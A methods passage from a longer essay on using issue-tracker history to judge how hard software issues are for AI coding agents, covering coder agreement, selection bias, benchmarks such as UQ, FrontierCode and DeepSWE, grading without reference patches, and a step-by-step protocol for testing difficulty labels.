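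An attempt counts as a technical failure only if there is positive evidence, such as a reviewer showing that the bug is still there, a test that the change broke, or the author writing that the approach doesn't work. An attempt that ended without explanation is "unclear", and one rejected as a duplicate or an unwanted feature is "another ending". If a reviewer asks for corrections and the author makes them, the attempt hasn't failed.

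Two people should code the attempts independently and measure their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 pull requests into technical failures and everything else. Each marks 30 as failures, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If each had picked 30 at random, they would have agreed on about 58 (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, so their agreement is much weaker than the 80% figure suggests.

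Ehsani and colleagues show how much a trial round can help. They reached a kappa of 0.55 on their first 50 pull requests, then discussed their disagreements, revised the categories and coded 50 more. They reported a kappa of 0.91 across all 100. Because that includes the 50 they had already discussed, it probably overstates how well they would agree on new ones. The final kappa should come only from attempts that neither coder has discussed.

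Agreement within a team also doesn't guarantee that another team would get the same results. Abujadallah and colleagues, whose kappa was 0.605, found no clear reason for rejection in 49% of their sample. Alam, Mondal and Roy, whose kappa was 0.82, put only about 6% of theirs in the category for unexplained closures, with Codex excluded to match the other sample. The samples came from the same collection, so most of this gap must reflect how willing the coders were to infer a reason. The two teams were much closer on faults in the code or its tests, at 17% and about 22%.

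This suggests that coders can identify technical failures fairly consistently if they don't have to explain all the other endings. It is still worth having somebody outside the team apply the written rules to a sample of attempts. The tester should then calculate each label twice, first counting unclear attempts as failures and then leaving them out. For an issue with one clear failure and two unclear attempts, the estimated chance of success is 0.20 the first way and 0.33 the second. If that difference would move the issue into another difficulty band, its count is too uncertain to use.

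## Selecting issues and grading agents on unsolved ones

Even if a tester classifies every failed attempt correctly, the count can be misleading if the benchmark's issues aren't typical of the tracker's. Testers have to choose a few hundred issues from thousands, and nearly every practical selection rule favours issues with a certain kind of history.

### Benchmarks built from merged fixes

The SWE-bench method includes only issues with a merged fix and tests, so it misses the issues that nobody solved. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had closed 54% of its issues, in a median of 0.82 days, and that the other 3,965 were still open. The paper suggests that the maintainers quickly handle the most solvable issues and put off the rest. If so, a benchmark built from OpenCode's fixes would consist almost entirely of the more solvable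 issues. But many of the open issues may have been new rather than hard, since users filed 3,103 issues in January 2026 alone.

Some benchmark builders look for harder tasks by keeping only large fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) excluded changes of ten lines or fewer, and its reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. This rule removes a lot of trivial work, but also short fixes that are hard to find. Most fixes for syzbot's Linux kernel bugs were that small, so the rule would discard them however long it took to trace the cause. The best pass rate on *SWE-Bench Pro* also rose quickly, so the rule didn't keep the benchmark hard for long.

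Selecting on a label can also make the label look worse than it is. Suppose that time to resolution has a correlation of 0.5 with agent failure across all of a project's issues, and a benchmark builder keeps only the slow ones. If the relationship is linear and equally scattered everywhere, the correlation within the benchmark is:

r_selected = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all issues, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of the label in the benchmark divided by its spread among all issues. If the selection halves the spread, a correlation of 0.5 among all issues falls to about 0.28 in the benchmark. The label is as informative as before, but its narrower range in the benchmark lowers the correlation.

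Another disadvantage of solved issues is that agents may have memorized them. OpenAI found signs of this in every frontier model it tested. Agents with internet access can also look up the fix. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark gives a zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

### A false correlation between difficulty and neglect

Open issues have no official fix for an agent to memorize, but a set of them has a different bias because it mixes hard issues with neglected ones.

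In a hypothetical project with 400 issues, half are hard, half are neglected, and the two traits are unrelated, so there are 100 issues of each combination. After two years, people have fixed only the easy issues that got attention. A tester who collects the open issues gets the other 300. Half of the 200 neglected issues are hard, as are all 100 that got attention. Difficulty and neglect have a correlation of −0.5 among the open issues, although the correlation was zero among all 400. Statisticians call this *collider bias*.

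Real projects are more complicated. In the next example, difficulty and neglect each cut the chance of a fix within two years to a third.

| Group | Filed | Chance of a fix | Fixed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, attended | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Easy, neglected | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Hard, attended | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Hard, neglected | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| **Hard share** | 50% | | 25% | 67% |

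The correlation between difficulty and neglect among the open issues is now −0.31. It is still zero among the fixed issues, but only because the two effects multiply exactly in this example. Only a quarter of the fixed issues are hard, which is a separate problem.

If a tester ran agents on only the 240 open issues, the agents would fail more often on the issues that had received plenty of attention. This pattern would come entirely from leaving out the fixed issues, so it would be wrong to conclude that the project directs its effort to hard problems or that people neglect issues because they are easy.

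However, testers can use the same pattern to find hard issues by looking for ones that are still open despite a lot of attention. Of the open issues that got attention, 88% are hard, compared with 56% of the neglected ones.

### UQ and three million unanswered questions

The closest precedent for this approach is *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites.

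| Filter | What it removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 3,000,000 |
| Fixed rules | Questions under two years old, or with too few views or votes | 33,916 |
| Model judges | Questions that seemed unclear, uncheckable or too easy | 7,685 |
| People | Duplicates, near-trivial questions and other poor candidates | 500 |

A question needed a minimum of 200 to 2,000 views and 5 to 75 net votes, depending on the site, and had to be in the top 10% of that site's unanswered questions by votes. These rules rightly favour questions that stayed unanswered despite attention, but view counts include readers who couldn't have solved the problem or didn't try.

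One of the rules requires that a question have no answers at all, not just no answer accepted by the person who asked. This makes it more likely that the question is really unsolved, but it also removes evidence of difficulty, because it excludes every question where a posted wrong answer shows that somebody tried and failed.

For the second filter, GPT-4o answered each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, estimated the chance that the answer was correct and the chance that experts in the field could solve the question. Nie and colleagues averaged three such judgments and kept a question only if the chance that the answer was correct was at most 40% and the chance that experts could solve it was at most 70%. The question also had to be clear, solvable in principle and objectively checkable.

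Before this filter, o4-mini's estimates of experts' chances of solving a question averaged 77.8%. Afterwards, they averaged 32.2%. Part of that drop is automatic, because the filter discards anything above 70%. The published averages imply that the discarded questions averaged about 91%. The 77.8% average is more informative than the drop, because it suggests that experts could probably solve most of the questions, even though these were among the most popular of their kind and had gone unanswered for at least two years. If the estimates were roughly right, most of the questions were unanswered because no suitable expert had taken the time.

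The 77.8% may be much too high, though, because there are good reasons to doubt the judge. It also gave GPT-4o's own answers an average 51.2% chance of being correct, which seems very high for a 2024 model on questions like these. In a separate test on difficult exam questions, o3-mini, given a simple prompt, approved about 440 of 500 answers, of which only 63 were correct. Models also especially overrated answers from their own developer's models, and OpenAI developed both GPT-4o and o4-mini.

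An overconfident judge also distorts the selection. If o4-mini marks a wrong answer from GPT-4o as correct, the filter discards the question as too easy, so the benchmark will lack hard questions that look easy. A better check would be to give experts a random sample of, say, 100 of the 33,916 questions and see how many they can solve in a day.

### Checking answers without a reference

Unsolved questions have no known answers to grade against, so Nie and colleagues used models to screen candidate answers before people checked them. Their main *validator*, built on OpenAI's o3, first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real one, then checks the facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage repeats its judgment three times, and the answer must pass every time.

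They tested several validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with known answers. The rates they published for the most precise one, which combined o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, imply these counts:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 16 | 24 |
| Rejected | 49 | 411 |

Only 40% of the answers the validator approved were correct, and it rejected three quarters of all correct answers. Its accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. When correct answers are this rare, a tester should ignore overall accuracy and look at the share of approved answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that the validator approves.

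Rankings based on validators weren't reliable either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first with at least one validator. The o3 validator put the models in the correct order, but nobody could have known that without the answers.

On the real benchmark, at least one model's answer passed the o3 validator for 144 of the 500 questions. People were able to check 91 of these questions and confirmed correct answers to 10 (11%). On the exam questions, 31% of the answers that passed the same validator were correct. Correct answers are presumably rarer for unsolved questions, which would explain the lower rate. A common failure was citing papers that don't exist.

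The UQ benchmark's website, *About Unsolved Questions*, still listed 10 solved questions in June 2026. OpenAI's o3 Pro had passed the validator on 75 questions, and four of those answers had been confirmed. GPT-5 had passed on 88, with none confirmed. If 11% of GPT-5's passing answers were correct, there would be about ten correct answers, so people had probably checked few of them. The site listed only nine models, none of them from 2026. The "unsolved" label on this site therefore partly reflects a shortage of reviewers, a problem that issue trackers also have.

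### What "open" means in mathematics

Mathematicians have a similar list that gets much more attention. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website that marks each one as open or solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one. The label therefore doesn't mean that anyone has tried to solve the problem and failed.

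*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 problems labelled open and experts then evaluated its results. They counted 13 as addressed, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. The paper warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since finding a paper isn't the same as proving a theorem and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open. It adds that "problem obscurity is not difficulty." *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes a similar point about Erdős problem 728, which was open but minor and was solved with known methods.

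One solution is to have an expert choose the issues. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the website's curator picked the open problems that looked most difficult and interesting. He also made sure that solving one shouldn't immediately solve another, much like removing duplicate issues. Expert selection loses the main advantage of tracker labels, which take no expert time, but a maintainer could do the same for a few dozen issues in an afternoon.

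The status of an open problem also needs regular checking. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) reviewed its collection, removed a problem whose answer was already in the literature, and moved four others to a separate set because they had been resolved in 2026.

Grading is easier in mathematics when a solution comes with a formal proof, because a program can check every step without knowing the answer in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI published its Astra model's results on ten open problems, all with machine-checked proofs. Benchmarks without formal proofs still rely on opinion. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses four models to grade answers to 82 open problems, and Astra had the highest average solve rate, 14%. Together, the tested models solved between 13 and 16 problems, depending on the grader. These totals are fairly close, but agreement among graders doesn't guarantee that their grades are correct.

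Even a formal proof can fail to solve a problem if the formal statement is weaker than the original one. This is a bigger concern in software, because an issue is usually a few informal paragraphs and somebody has to decide what would count as solving it.

### Reproducers as a substitute for reference tests

For a bug, the nearest equivalent to a formal statement is a *reproducer*, a small program or test that triggers the failure. To grade an agent without a reference patch, a tester first confirms that the reproducer fails on the current code, then runs it again with the project's existing tests after the agent has made its change.

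A reproducer can show only that a particular symptom is gone. Grosse's report about Django usernames listed two places with the faulty pattern. If a reproducer tested a username with a trailing line break in only one of them, an agent could pass by fixing that place and leaving the other. An agent could also hide a crash by catching the error without correcting its cause. Several reproducers that trigger the bug in different ways would make both shortcuts harder.

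The agent's own tests can provide another check. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) run these tests on the original, broken code and require them to fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. This works equally well for an unsolved issue, although an agent that misunderstands the problem can write a test that fails for the wrong reason.

Requiring a reproducer changes which issues enter the benchmark. According to the R Project's *Reducing the Backlog of Open Bug Reports* (2025), maintainers of the statistical language R usually resolve urgent bugs quickly if they are easy to reproduce, while others can stay open for a long time. Long-open issues are therefore less likely to come with a reproducer. The requirement also excludes bugs that nobody can trigger reliably, such as many data races in the Linux kernel. These are among the bugs that have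 most plausibly stayed open because they are difficult.

Writing the missing reproducers used to take a lot of skilled labour. Hernanz reports that Next.js now has separate agents that reproduce issues, write end-to-end tests and find the change that introduced a bug. This should make more open issues gradable, but it adds another selection effect. If an agent must reproduce a bug before the bug enters the benchmark, the benchmark will contain only bugs that an agent can at least get started on.

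A tester can also save an agent's attempts at open issues and grade them once the maintainers publish a fix and tests, much as PROBE used later fixes to identify bugs in old code. The agent can't have memorized the fix, because it didn't exist when the agent made its attempt. But the tester may wait years for the hardest issues, and can never grade the ones that nobody solves.

### Maintainers as graders

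Feature requests have no failure to reproduce, and even for bugs, passing the tests doesn't mean a project would accept the change. METR measured this difference in a March 2026 note. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which were which.

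The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years earlier. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the scores from the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

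This result understates what the models could do, because each had only one try, while a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's objections. The models are also more than a year old now, and METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The result is more useful as a warning that an issue's solve rate depends on how solutions are graded. Agents may solve an issue 80% of the time by one reasonable standard and 50% of the time by another.

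Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Rejections of the second kind are weak evidence of how hard the issue was. A tester should record them separately, as METR did, and probably exclude them when checking a difficulty label taken from the issue tracker.

The rejected human patches also show that yes-or-no decisions are noisy. Maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a mergeable change on average, and rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. Most of the disagreement was therefore about the last few corrections. This noise doesn't explain the gap between maintainers and tests, which remained about as large when METR counted any patch more than 80% of the way there as successful.

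A tester grading unsolved issues has no human patch to compare with. The best substitute is probably to mix in solved issues from the same project, with their reference patches, without telling reviewers which issues are solved. If the reviewers reject a third of the known fixes, the tester can roughly estimate what share of good solutions to the unsolved issues they are also rejecting. Nie and colleagues did something similar when they set aside 30 answered questions to test their validators.

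### FrontierCode and DeepSWE

Reviewing every patch by hand is slow, so Lu and colleagues, at the AI company Cognition, turned maintainers' standards into written rubrics. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 repositories and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a maintainer would not compromise on. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

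To look for weaknesses in the rubric, each task's author also tries to get a good score with a bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one. If the valid solution fails, the rubric is too strict. A benchmark of unsolved issues could use the first check, but the second isn't possible until someone has solved the issue.

Cognition divided the tasks by difficulty. At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. This implies about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. If the ranking were based on agents' results, such a wide spread would be unsurprising and couldn't serve as independent evidence for a tracker label.

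Part of the difficulty is unrelated to solving the problem. One task asks for a function that prints warnings, and for the whole codebase to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the new function for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the remaining lines directly to the same output. Users would see the same text, but the solution fails because one of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the new function. A maintainer could fairly insist on this, since someone might later change where warnings go. But the issue's history is unlikely to predict this failure, because no human would have found the request hard.

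DeepSWE, made by the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks based on 91 active repositories. The tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, as Epoch AI explains, so agents can't have memorized an official fix. Hand-written programs grade the agents' work by checking how the software behaves, and they accept any implementation that works.

Unresolved issues motivated some of DeepSWE's tasks, so it partly addresses the problem of missing fixes. An expert solves an open request privately and writes a grader for it, while the request stays unsolved in public. This excludes problems that the experts can't solve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* provides over 36,000 results for individual tasks from 68 agent configurations. A tester could use these to check whether the tasks that came from unresolved issues are harder than the others.

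DeepSWE's tasks are also much bigger. Datacurve reports that their reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with about 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. It also estimates that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept 8% of wrong solutions and reject 25% of correct ones. Datacurve has an interest in finding faults in a competing benchmark, but OpenAI also found many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

Patch size is a poor guide to which benchmark is harder. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the DeepSWE tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, which generally need smaller patches, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because FrontierCode uses a weighted score rather than a pass rate. But the order of the models is reversed, so the benchmarks evidently measure somewhat different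 skills. If time to resolution predicts failure on one of them, it may not on the other.

### Agents on long-open issues

The largest body of evidence on agents and old issues comes from the .NET runtime, which runs programs written in C# and related languages. In March 2026, Microsoft published figures on 878 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent had made there over ten months. Of these, 464 were linked to an issue.

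| Age of the issue when the agent started | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 180 | 39% |
| 1 day to 3 months | 108 | 23% |
| 3 months to 2 years | 83 | 18% |
| Over 2 years | 93 | 20% |

Some of the issues were nine years old. Microsoft describes the oldest group as problems that the responsible engineers had agreed to fix but that never became anyone's top priority. These are neglected issues, as in the earlier example, and probably mostly easy.

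Maintainers merged 67.9% of the agent's pull requests that they had decided on. That figure combines new and old issues, so it doesn't show whether age made failure more likely. It also misses cases where an unmerged pull request was useful. One old issue asked for the regular-expression parser to reject certain odd patterns. The agent made the change correctly but had to alter existing tests, which showed the maintainer that the current behaviour was deliberate. He closed both the pull request and the issue. A script would count this as a failed attempt at a hard problem, even though the right solution was to leave the parser unchanged.

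Another of the agent's fixes changed a single line in a part of the regular-expression code that the maintainer didn't know well. Reviewing the fix took him five minutes, but he estimated that finding the cause himself would have taken hours, perhaps a day. SWE-Bench Pro would have excluded this fix because it falls below the benchmark's minimum size for changes. Across all the agent's pull requests, the success rate was 80% for changes of 1 to 10 lines and 64% for those of 101 to 500, but rose to 72% for changes of more than 1,000 lines. Microsoft thinks the largest changes did well because they were often mechanical and carefully specified.

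Smaller projects have also worked through old issues, with and without agents. Developers paid by a German public fund reduced the number of open bug reports for R by about 25% in two months. A contributor to Plone, a system for managing websites, used Claude to review every issue more than a year old and closed about 200 of the project's 517 open issues, many of them about technology that Plone no longer uses. These figures are better evidence of neglect than of what agents can solve, because an issue can be closed without being fixed.

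None of these projects chose old issues at random. The .NET maintainer who assigned more than 20 issues to an agent first checked that each one was clear, manageable in scope and probably within the agent's abilities. This was sensible, but it makes the results hard to use for testing a difficulty label such as age. If maintainers give agents only the old issues that look easy, agents will do about as well on old issues as on new ones, even in a project where most old issues are hard.

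## Testing a label against agent results

Benchmark results are better for testing a label than results on issues that maintainers picked for their agents, because agents normally attempt every benchmark task, whatever its history. A tester can look up each issue's filing date and check whether agents fail more often on the issues that took longest to fix.

The agent results and the issue trackers are both public, so testing a label requires no new agent runs. But no published study appears to have tested time to resolution, issue age or failed human attempts against language-model agents' results on a whole benchmark, though two studies come close.

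### Published tests of calendar time

Motwani, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Do automated program repair techniques repair hard and important bugs?*, studied seven automatic repair techniques from an earlier generation of tools. They collected 409 defects in C and Java programs, found the time between report and resolution for 319 of them, and compared these times with existing results for the techniques. A technique's ability to produce a patch had "little to no consistent correlation" with time to resolution.

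This is evidence against time to resolution as a label. The sample was large enough to show some effects, since the C techniques failed more often on defects with larger fixes. But these techniques had little in common with today's agents. Most of them tried small code changes until the tests passed, and one could only delete lines. They worked from the tests rather than the bug report, so a vague description that confused developers for months wouldn't have affected them.

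In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed the results of 19 language-model agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved and 29 that every agent solved. Twelve of the never-solved tasks had a reference patch that changed at most ten lines in one file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these 12 with 25 always-solved tasks that had similarly small patches. Issue age, one of the 90 features they compared, did not differ significantly between the groups.

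With groups this small, only a strong relationship would have shown up. If you pair each never-solved task with each always-solved one, the never-solved task has to be older in about 70% of the pairs for the difference to be significant. The paper's feature table also doesn't define issue age, which could mean the wait before the fix or how long ago the issue was filed. Five of the 90 features differed significantly, but you would expect four or five to do so by chance. The strongest difference, in the number of tests a solution has to fix, is probably real, though it may partly reflect unfair tests.

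At least one of the 12 tasks looks like the kind of issue that a tracker label should identify as hard. On high-resolution screens, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution internally. A bug made it save the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time somebody saved and reloaded the figure. The fix takes three lines, and the engineers who checked the task rated it at under 15 minutes. Both measures suggest an easy task, but all 19 agents failed it.

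### How well other predictors do

A tracker label is worth adding only if it improves on what testers can already predict. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, by Al-Haque and Johnson, reports the largest test of other predictors. It covers 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. One agent (Qwen3-Coder-480B on the OpenHands scaffold) attempted each task 4.8 times on average. Al-Haque and Johnson trained a model on 80% of the tasks to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once, and tested it on the rest.

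They measured success mainly by *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen solved task a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

| Features in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Reference patch | .846 |
| Repository | .839 |
| Issue text | .599 |
| Patch and repository | .861 |
| All three | .863 |

The most useful features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate places the patch edits and the distance between them. A fix scattered across a file is therefore harder for the agent than a compact one. Tasks in large repositories with many top-level folders were also harder. Issue text added almost nothing overall, though it mattered more for tasks of average difficulty.

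The result for repository features is probably too optimistic. Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, with an average of 29 tasks per repository, so most test tasks came from repositories that were also in the training data. Features such as the number of files hardly vary within a repository, so the model could use them to identify the repository and base its prediction on the agent's success rate there. That wouldn't work for a new repository.

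Lee and colleagues used a stricter test for DARE, their model of agent failure rates. DARE has 151 features from the issue, the repository, the reference patch and the tests. They divided 2,594 tasks into four sets, trained the model on three and used it to predict the order of difficulty of the tasks in the fourth.

| Set left out of training | Tasks | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
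|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | .621 | 72% |
| Rest of SWE-bench Lite | 207 | .541 | 69% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 1,587 | .566 | 74% |
| SWE-bench-Live Lite | 300 | .476 | 68% |

The first three sets come from the same 12 projects. The last comes from a separate, newer benchmark, so .476 is the best guide to how well the model would do on unfamiliar projects. The part of the prediction based on repository features had a correlation of only .03 with the actual failure rates there, which supports the suspicion about the .839 above.

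Human estimates of working time also predict success. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined three tools that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each solved about half of SWE-bench Verified, but only 13% to 20% of the 45 tasks estimated to take an hour or more. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) tested a weaker agent, which solved about 45% of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, 19% of those estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour, and none of the 45 longer ones.

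A time-based tracker label will probably do worse than this, because calendar time is a noisy indicator of working time. Krsteski and Meyer used difficulties fitted to agents' results to predict human times for 1,676 tasks, and got a rank correlation of .42. Suppose a tracker label has a correlation of .3 with human time and predicts agent failure only through it. Its correlation with agent failure would be roughly .3 × .42, or .13.

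A weak correlation can still come with large differences in success rate between groups of issues. In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), an agent solved 82% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when its own patch changed fewer than five lines and 42% when it changed more than 100, yet the correlation between patch size and success was only −.20. Most patches are far from both extremes, so the difference in success rate between the smallest and largest patches has little effect on the correlation.

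### High AUC without information about difficulty

AUC is a misleading measure of difficulty predictions when the data combines several agents. Suppose two agents make the same number of attempts, and one solves 80% of its tasks and the other 20%. A model that assigns every task the same difficulty will give the strong agent's attempts higher predicted chances of success. If you pick one successful and one failed attempt at random, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the success belongs to the strong agent and the failure to the weak one, so the model ranks the pair correctly. There is a 32% chance that both attempts belong to the same agent, which is a tie and counts as half correct. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the model has no information about which tasks are harder.

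Krsteski and Meyer demonstrated this with real results for 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They kept the estimates of the agents' abilities but replaced the tasks' difficulties with uninformative values:

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC | Pairs within a benchmark ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Value fitted to the agents' results | .937 | 100% |
| Average for its benchmark | .806 | 0% |
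| The same value for every task | .715 | 0% |
| Another task's value, at random | .610 | 50% |

(The zeros are there because a tie counts as a wrong answer in the last column.)

An AUC of .75 might therefore be only slightly better than a predictor would get with no information about difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson's AUC of .863 doesn't have this problem, because all their results come from one agent. Krsteski and Meyer criticize Ge and colleagues' use of AUC, but Ge and colleagues compared their predictions for new tasks with a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate. The improvement over that baseline is informative even though the AUC alone isn't.

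Differences between agents don't affect rank correlation, but differences between groups of tasks can similarly inflate it. Assigning every task its benchmark's average difficulty gives a rank correlation of .52 with the fitted difficulties. *Messier* (2026), which describes a larger version of the same data, reports a baseline that scores .47 across benchmarks but −.08 after adjusting for each benchmark's average and spread. A model that reads the task instructions drops from .48 to .26, so its lead over the baseline grows from .01 to .34 with the adjustment.

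### Step 1: join histories to results

The tester first needs a table of which agents solved which issues. The official SWE-bench records, which Lee and colleagues used, are one source. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* has results for 82 agents on 2,078 issues in eight programming languages, but only 33% of the possible results are present. Because different agents attempted different issues, the tester can either calculate failure rates from agents that attempted every issue in a repository or use item response theory.

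Next, the tester traces each task's pull request to the issue it fixed and records the filing date and any failed human attempts. If a pull request fixed several issues, the tester should choose one by the same rule for every task, such as always using the earliest. The agent's copy of the code dates from just before the fix, so an issue's age at that point nearly equals its time to resolution. One test therefore covers both labels, but only for issues that somebody eventually fixed.

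Defective tasks should be removed before anyone looks at the tracker labels. One way to find candidates is to look for tasks that are much harder than their features suggest. Krsteski and Meyer describe a Django task that their model predicted would be about average in difficulty, but that agents solved only 9% of the time. OpenAI's audit had flagged it for missing information. Krsteski and Meyer checked only two audited tasks this way, so someone should read a task with a surprising result before deciding whether to remove it.

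### Step 2: compare issues within each repository

The tester then calculates the rank correlation between the label and the failure rate separately for each repository. To see why, suppose repository A is a small library with quick maintainers and repository B is a compiler with overworked ones.

| Issue | Days to resolution | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 20% |
| A2 | 4 | 40% |
| A3 | 6 | 10% |
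| A4 | 8 | 30% |
| B1 | 100 | 70% |
| B2 | 200 | 90% |
| B3 | 300 | 60% |
| B4 | 400 | 80% |

The rank correlation across all eight issues is .76, which would be higher than any result in DARE's table, but within each repository it is exactly zero. The label puts 22 of the 28 pairs in the right order, but 16 of those 22 have one issue from each repository. It gets six of the 12 pairs within a repository right, about what guessing would get.

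In this example, time to resolution adds no useful information once the repository is known. Replacing each issue's time with its repository's average raises the overall correlation to .87, because the differences within each repository were only noise. A benchmark builder who used the label to find hard issues in repository B would be choosing at random.

Adjusting for a confounding factor can even reverse a relationship. Agents that take more steps usually appear to fail more often, because hard tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared successful and failed runs on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer, which revealed a benefit of extra steps that task difficulty had hidden.

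Correlations from single repositories are often too imprecise to interpret. If a label has no real relationship with failure, its correlation in a sample of n issues will typically differ from zero by about 1 ÷ √(n − 1), which is .19 for 30 issues and .03 for the 850 Django tasks in SWE-bench. A correlation of .13 would therefore be very weak evidence of a relationship in the small sample but fairly strong evidence in Django. The tester can average the correlations, weighting each repository by its number of issues. Resampling whole repositories rather than single issues gives a confidence interval that reflects how well the result would carry over to new projects, though the interval will be rough with only a dozen repositories.

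### Step 3: add the label to an existing model

A label can correlate with agent failure within repositories and still be redundant. Issues with large fixes may take longer to resolve and be harder for agents, in which case patch size already contains the label's information. The tester should train one model to predict agent failure from patch size, repository size and issue text, train another on the same features plus the tracker label, and compare how well each model's predictions rank-correlate with agent results on unseen repositories. The label should be an issue's rank within its own repository, so that the second model can't use it to identify slow projects.

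A useless label can appear to improve predictions by luck. To check for this, the tester can shuffle the label's values among the issues within each repository, retrain the model, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the real label improves predictions more than 95% of the shuffled labels do, the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

The whole comparison should then be repeated without patch size, because an unsolved issue has no reference patch. Without that patch, current models for predicting difficulty lose most of the information they rely on. In DARE, every feature group whose contribution correlated above .2 with difficulty uses the reference patch or its tests. The contribution of the issue description alone correlated at only .05.

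Other studies that did not use the patch got somewhat better results. Krsteski and Meyer used the task description, the benchmark's metadata and measures of how predictable a worked-out approach to the task was for language models. They reached a rank correlation of .40 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmarks, but only .23 on benchmarks that were not in the training data. Their benchmarks also include mathematics and web browsing, so the figures for coding alone could differ.

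*What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) used 3,180 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent, and their issues, to predict whether maintainers would merge a pull request. The model used the amount of discussion, the project's earlier pull requests and ratings of the issue's text, and its AUC was .72. The same projects could appear in the training and test data, and a rejected pull request doesn't always mean that the agent failed. The features Sayagh lists don't include issue age, but the filing dates are on GitHub, so a follow-up study could easily add it.

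A tracker label could therefore be redundant for solved issues but still useful for unsolved ones. A label that has a correlation of .13 with failure may add almost nothing when patch size is known. For unsolved issues, patch size is unknown, so the existing predictions are weaker and the same label could improve them more. This assumes that the relationship found in solved issues also holds for unsolved ones, which a tester can check only by grading agents on a sample of them.

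### Step 4: repeat with newer agents and issues

Evaluators should repeat the test for each generation of agents. The order of tasks by failure rate has been fairly stable on SWE-bench Verified, but a tracker label may reflect only some of what makes tasks hard. For example, if long-open issues mostly involve tracing a fault through a large codebase, and newer agents get much better at this, the label's correlation with failure rate will fall.

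Memorization is another reason to use newer issues. The safest rule is to include only issues filed after an agent's training data ends, but this excludes the long waits the test is meant to study. If the training data ends in January and the test takes place in December, no issue in the test can have taken more than 11 months to fix. This narrower range of times also lowers the correlation between the label and agent results.

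A second test can include older issues as long as the fix came after the training data ended. The agent can't have memorized the reference patch, but it may have seen years of discussion, including descriptions of failed attempts. That could make long-open issues easier for it and hide a real relationship between the label and difficulty. If the two tests agree, memorization probably isn't responsible for the result.

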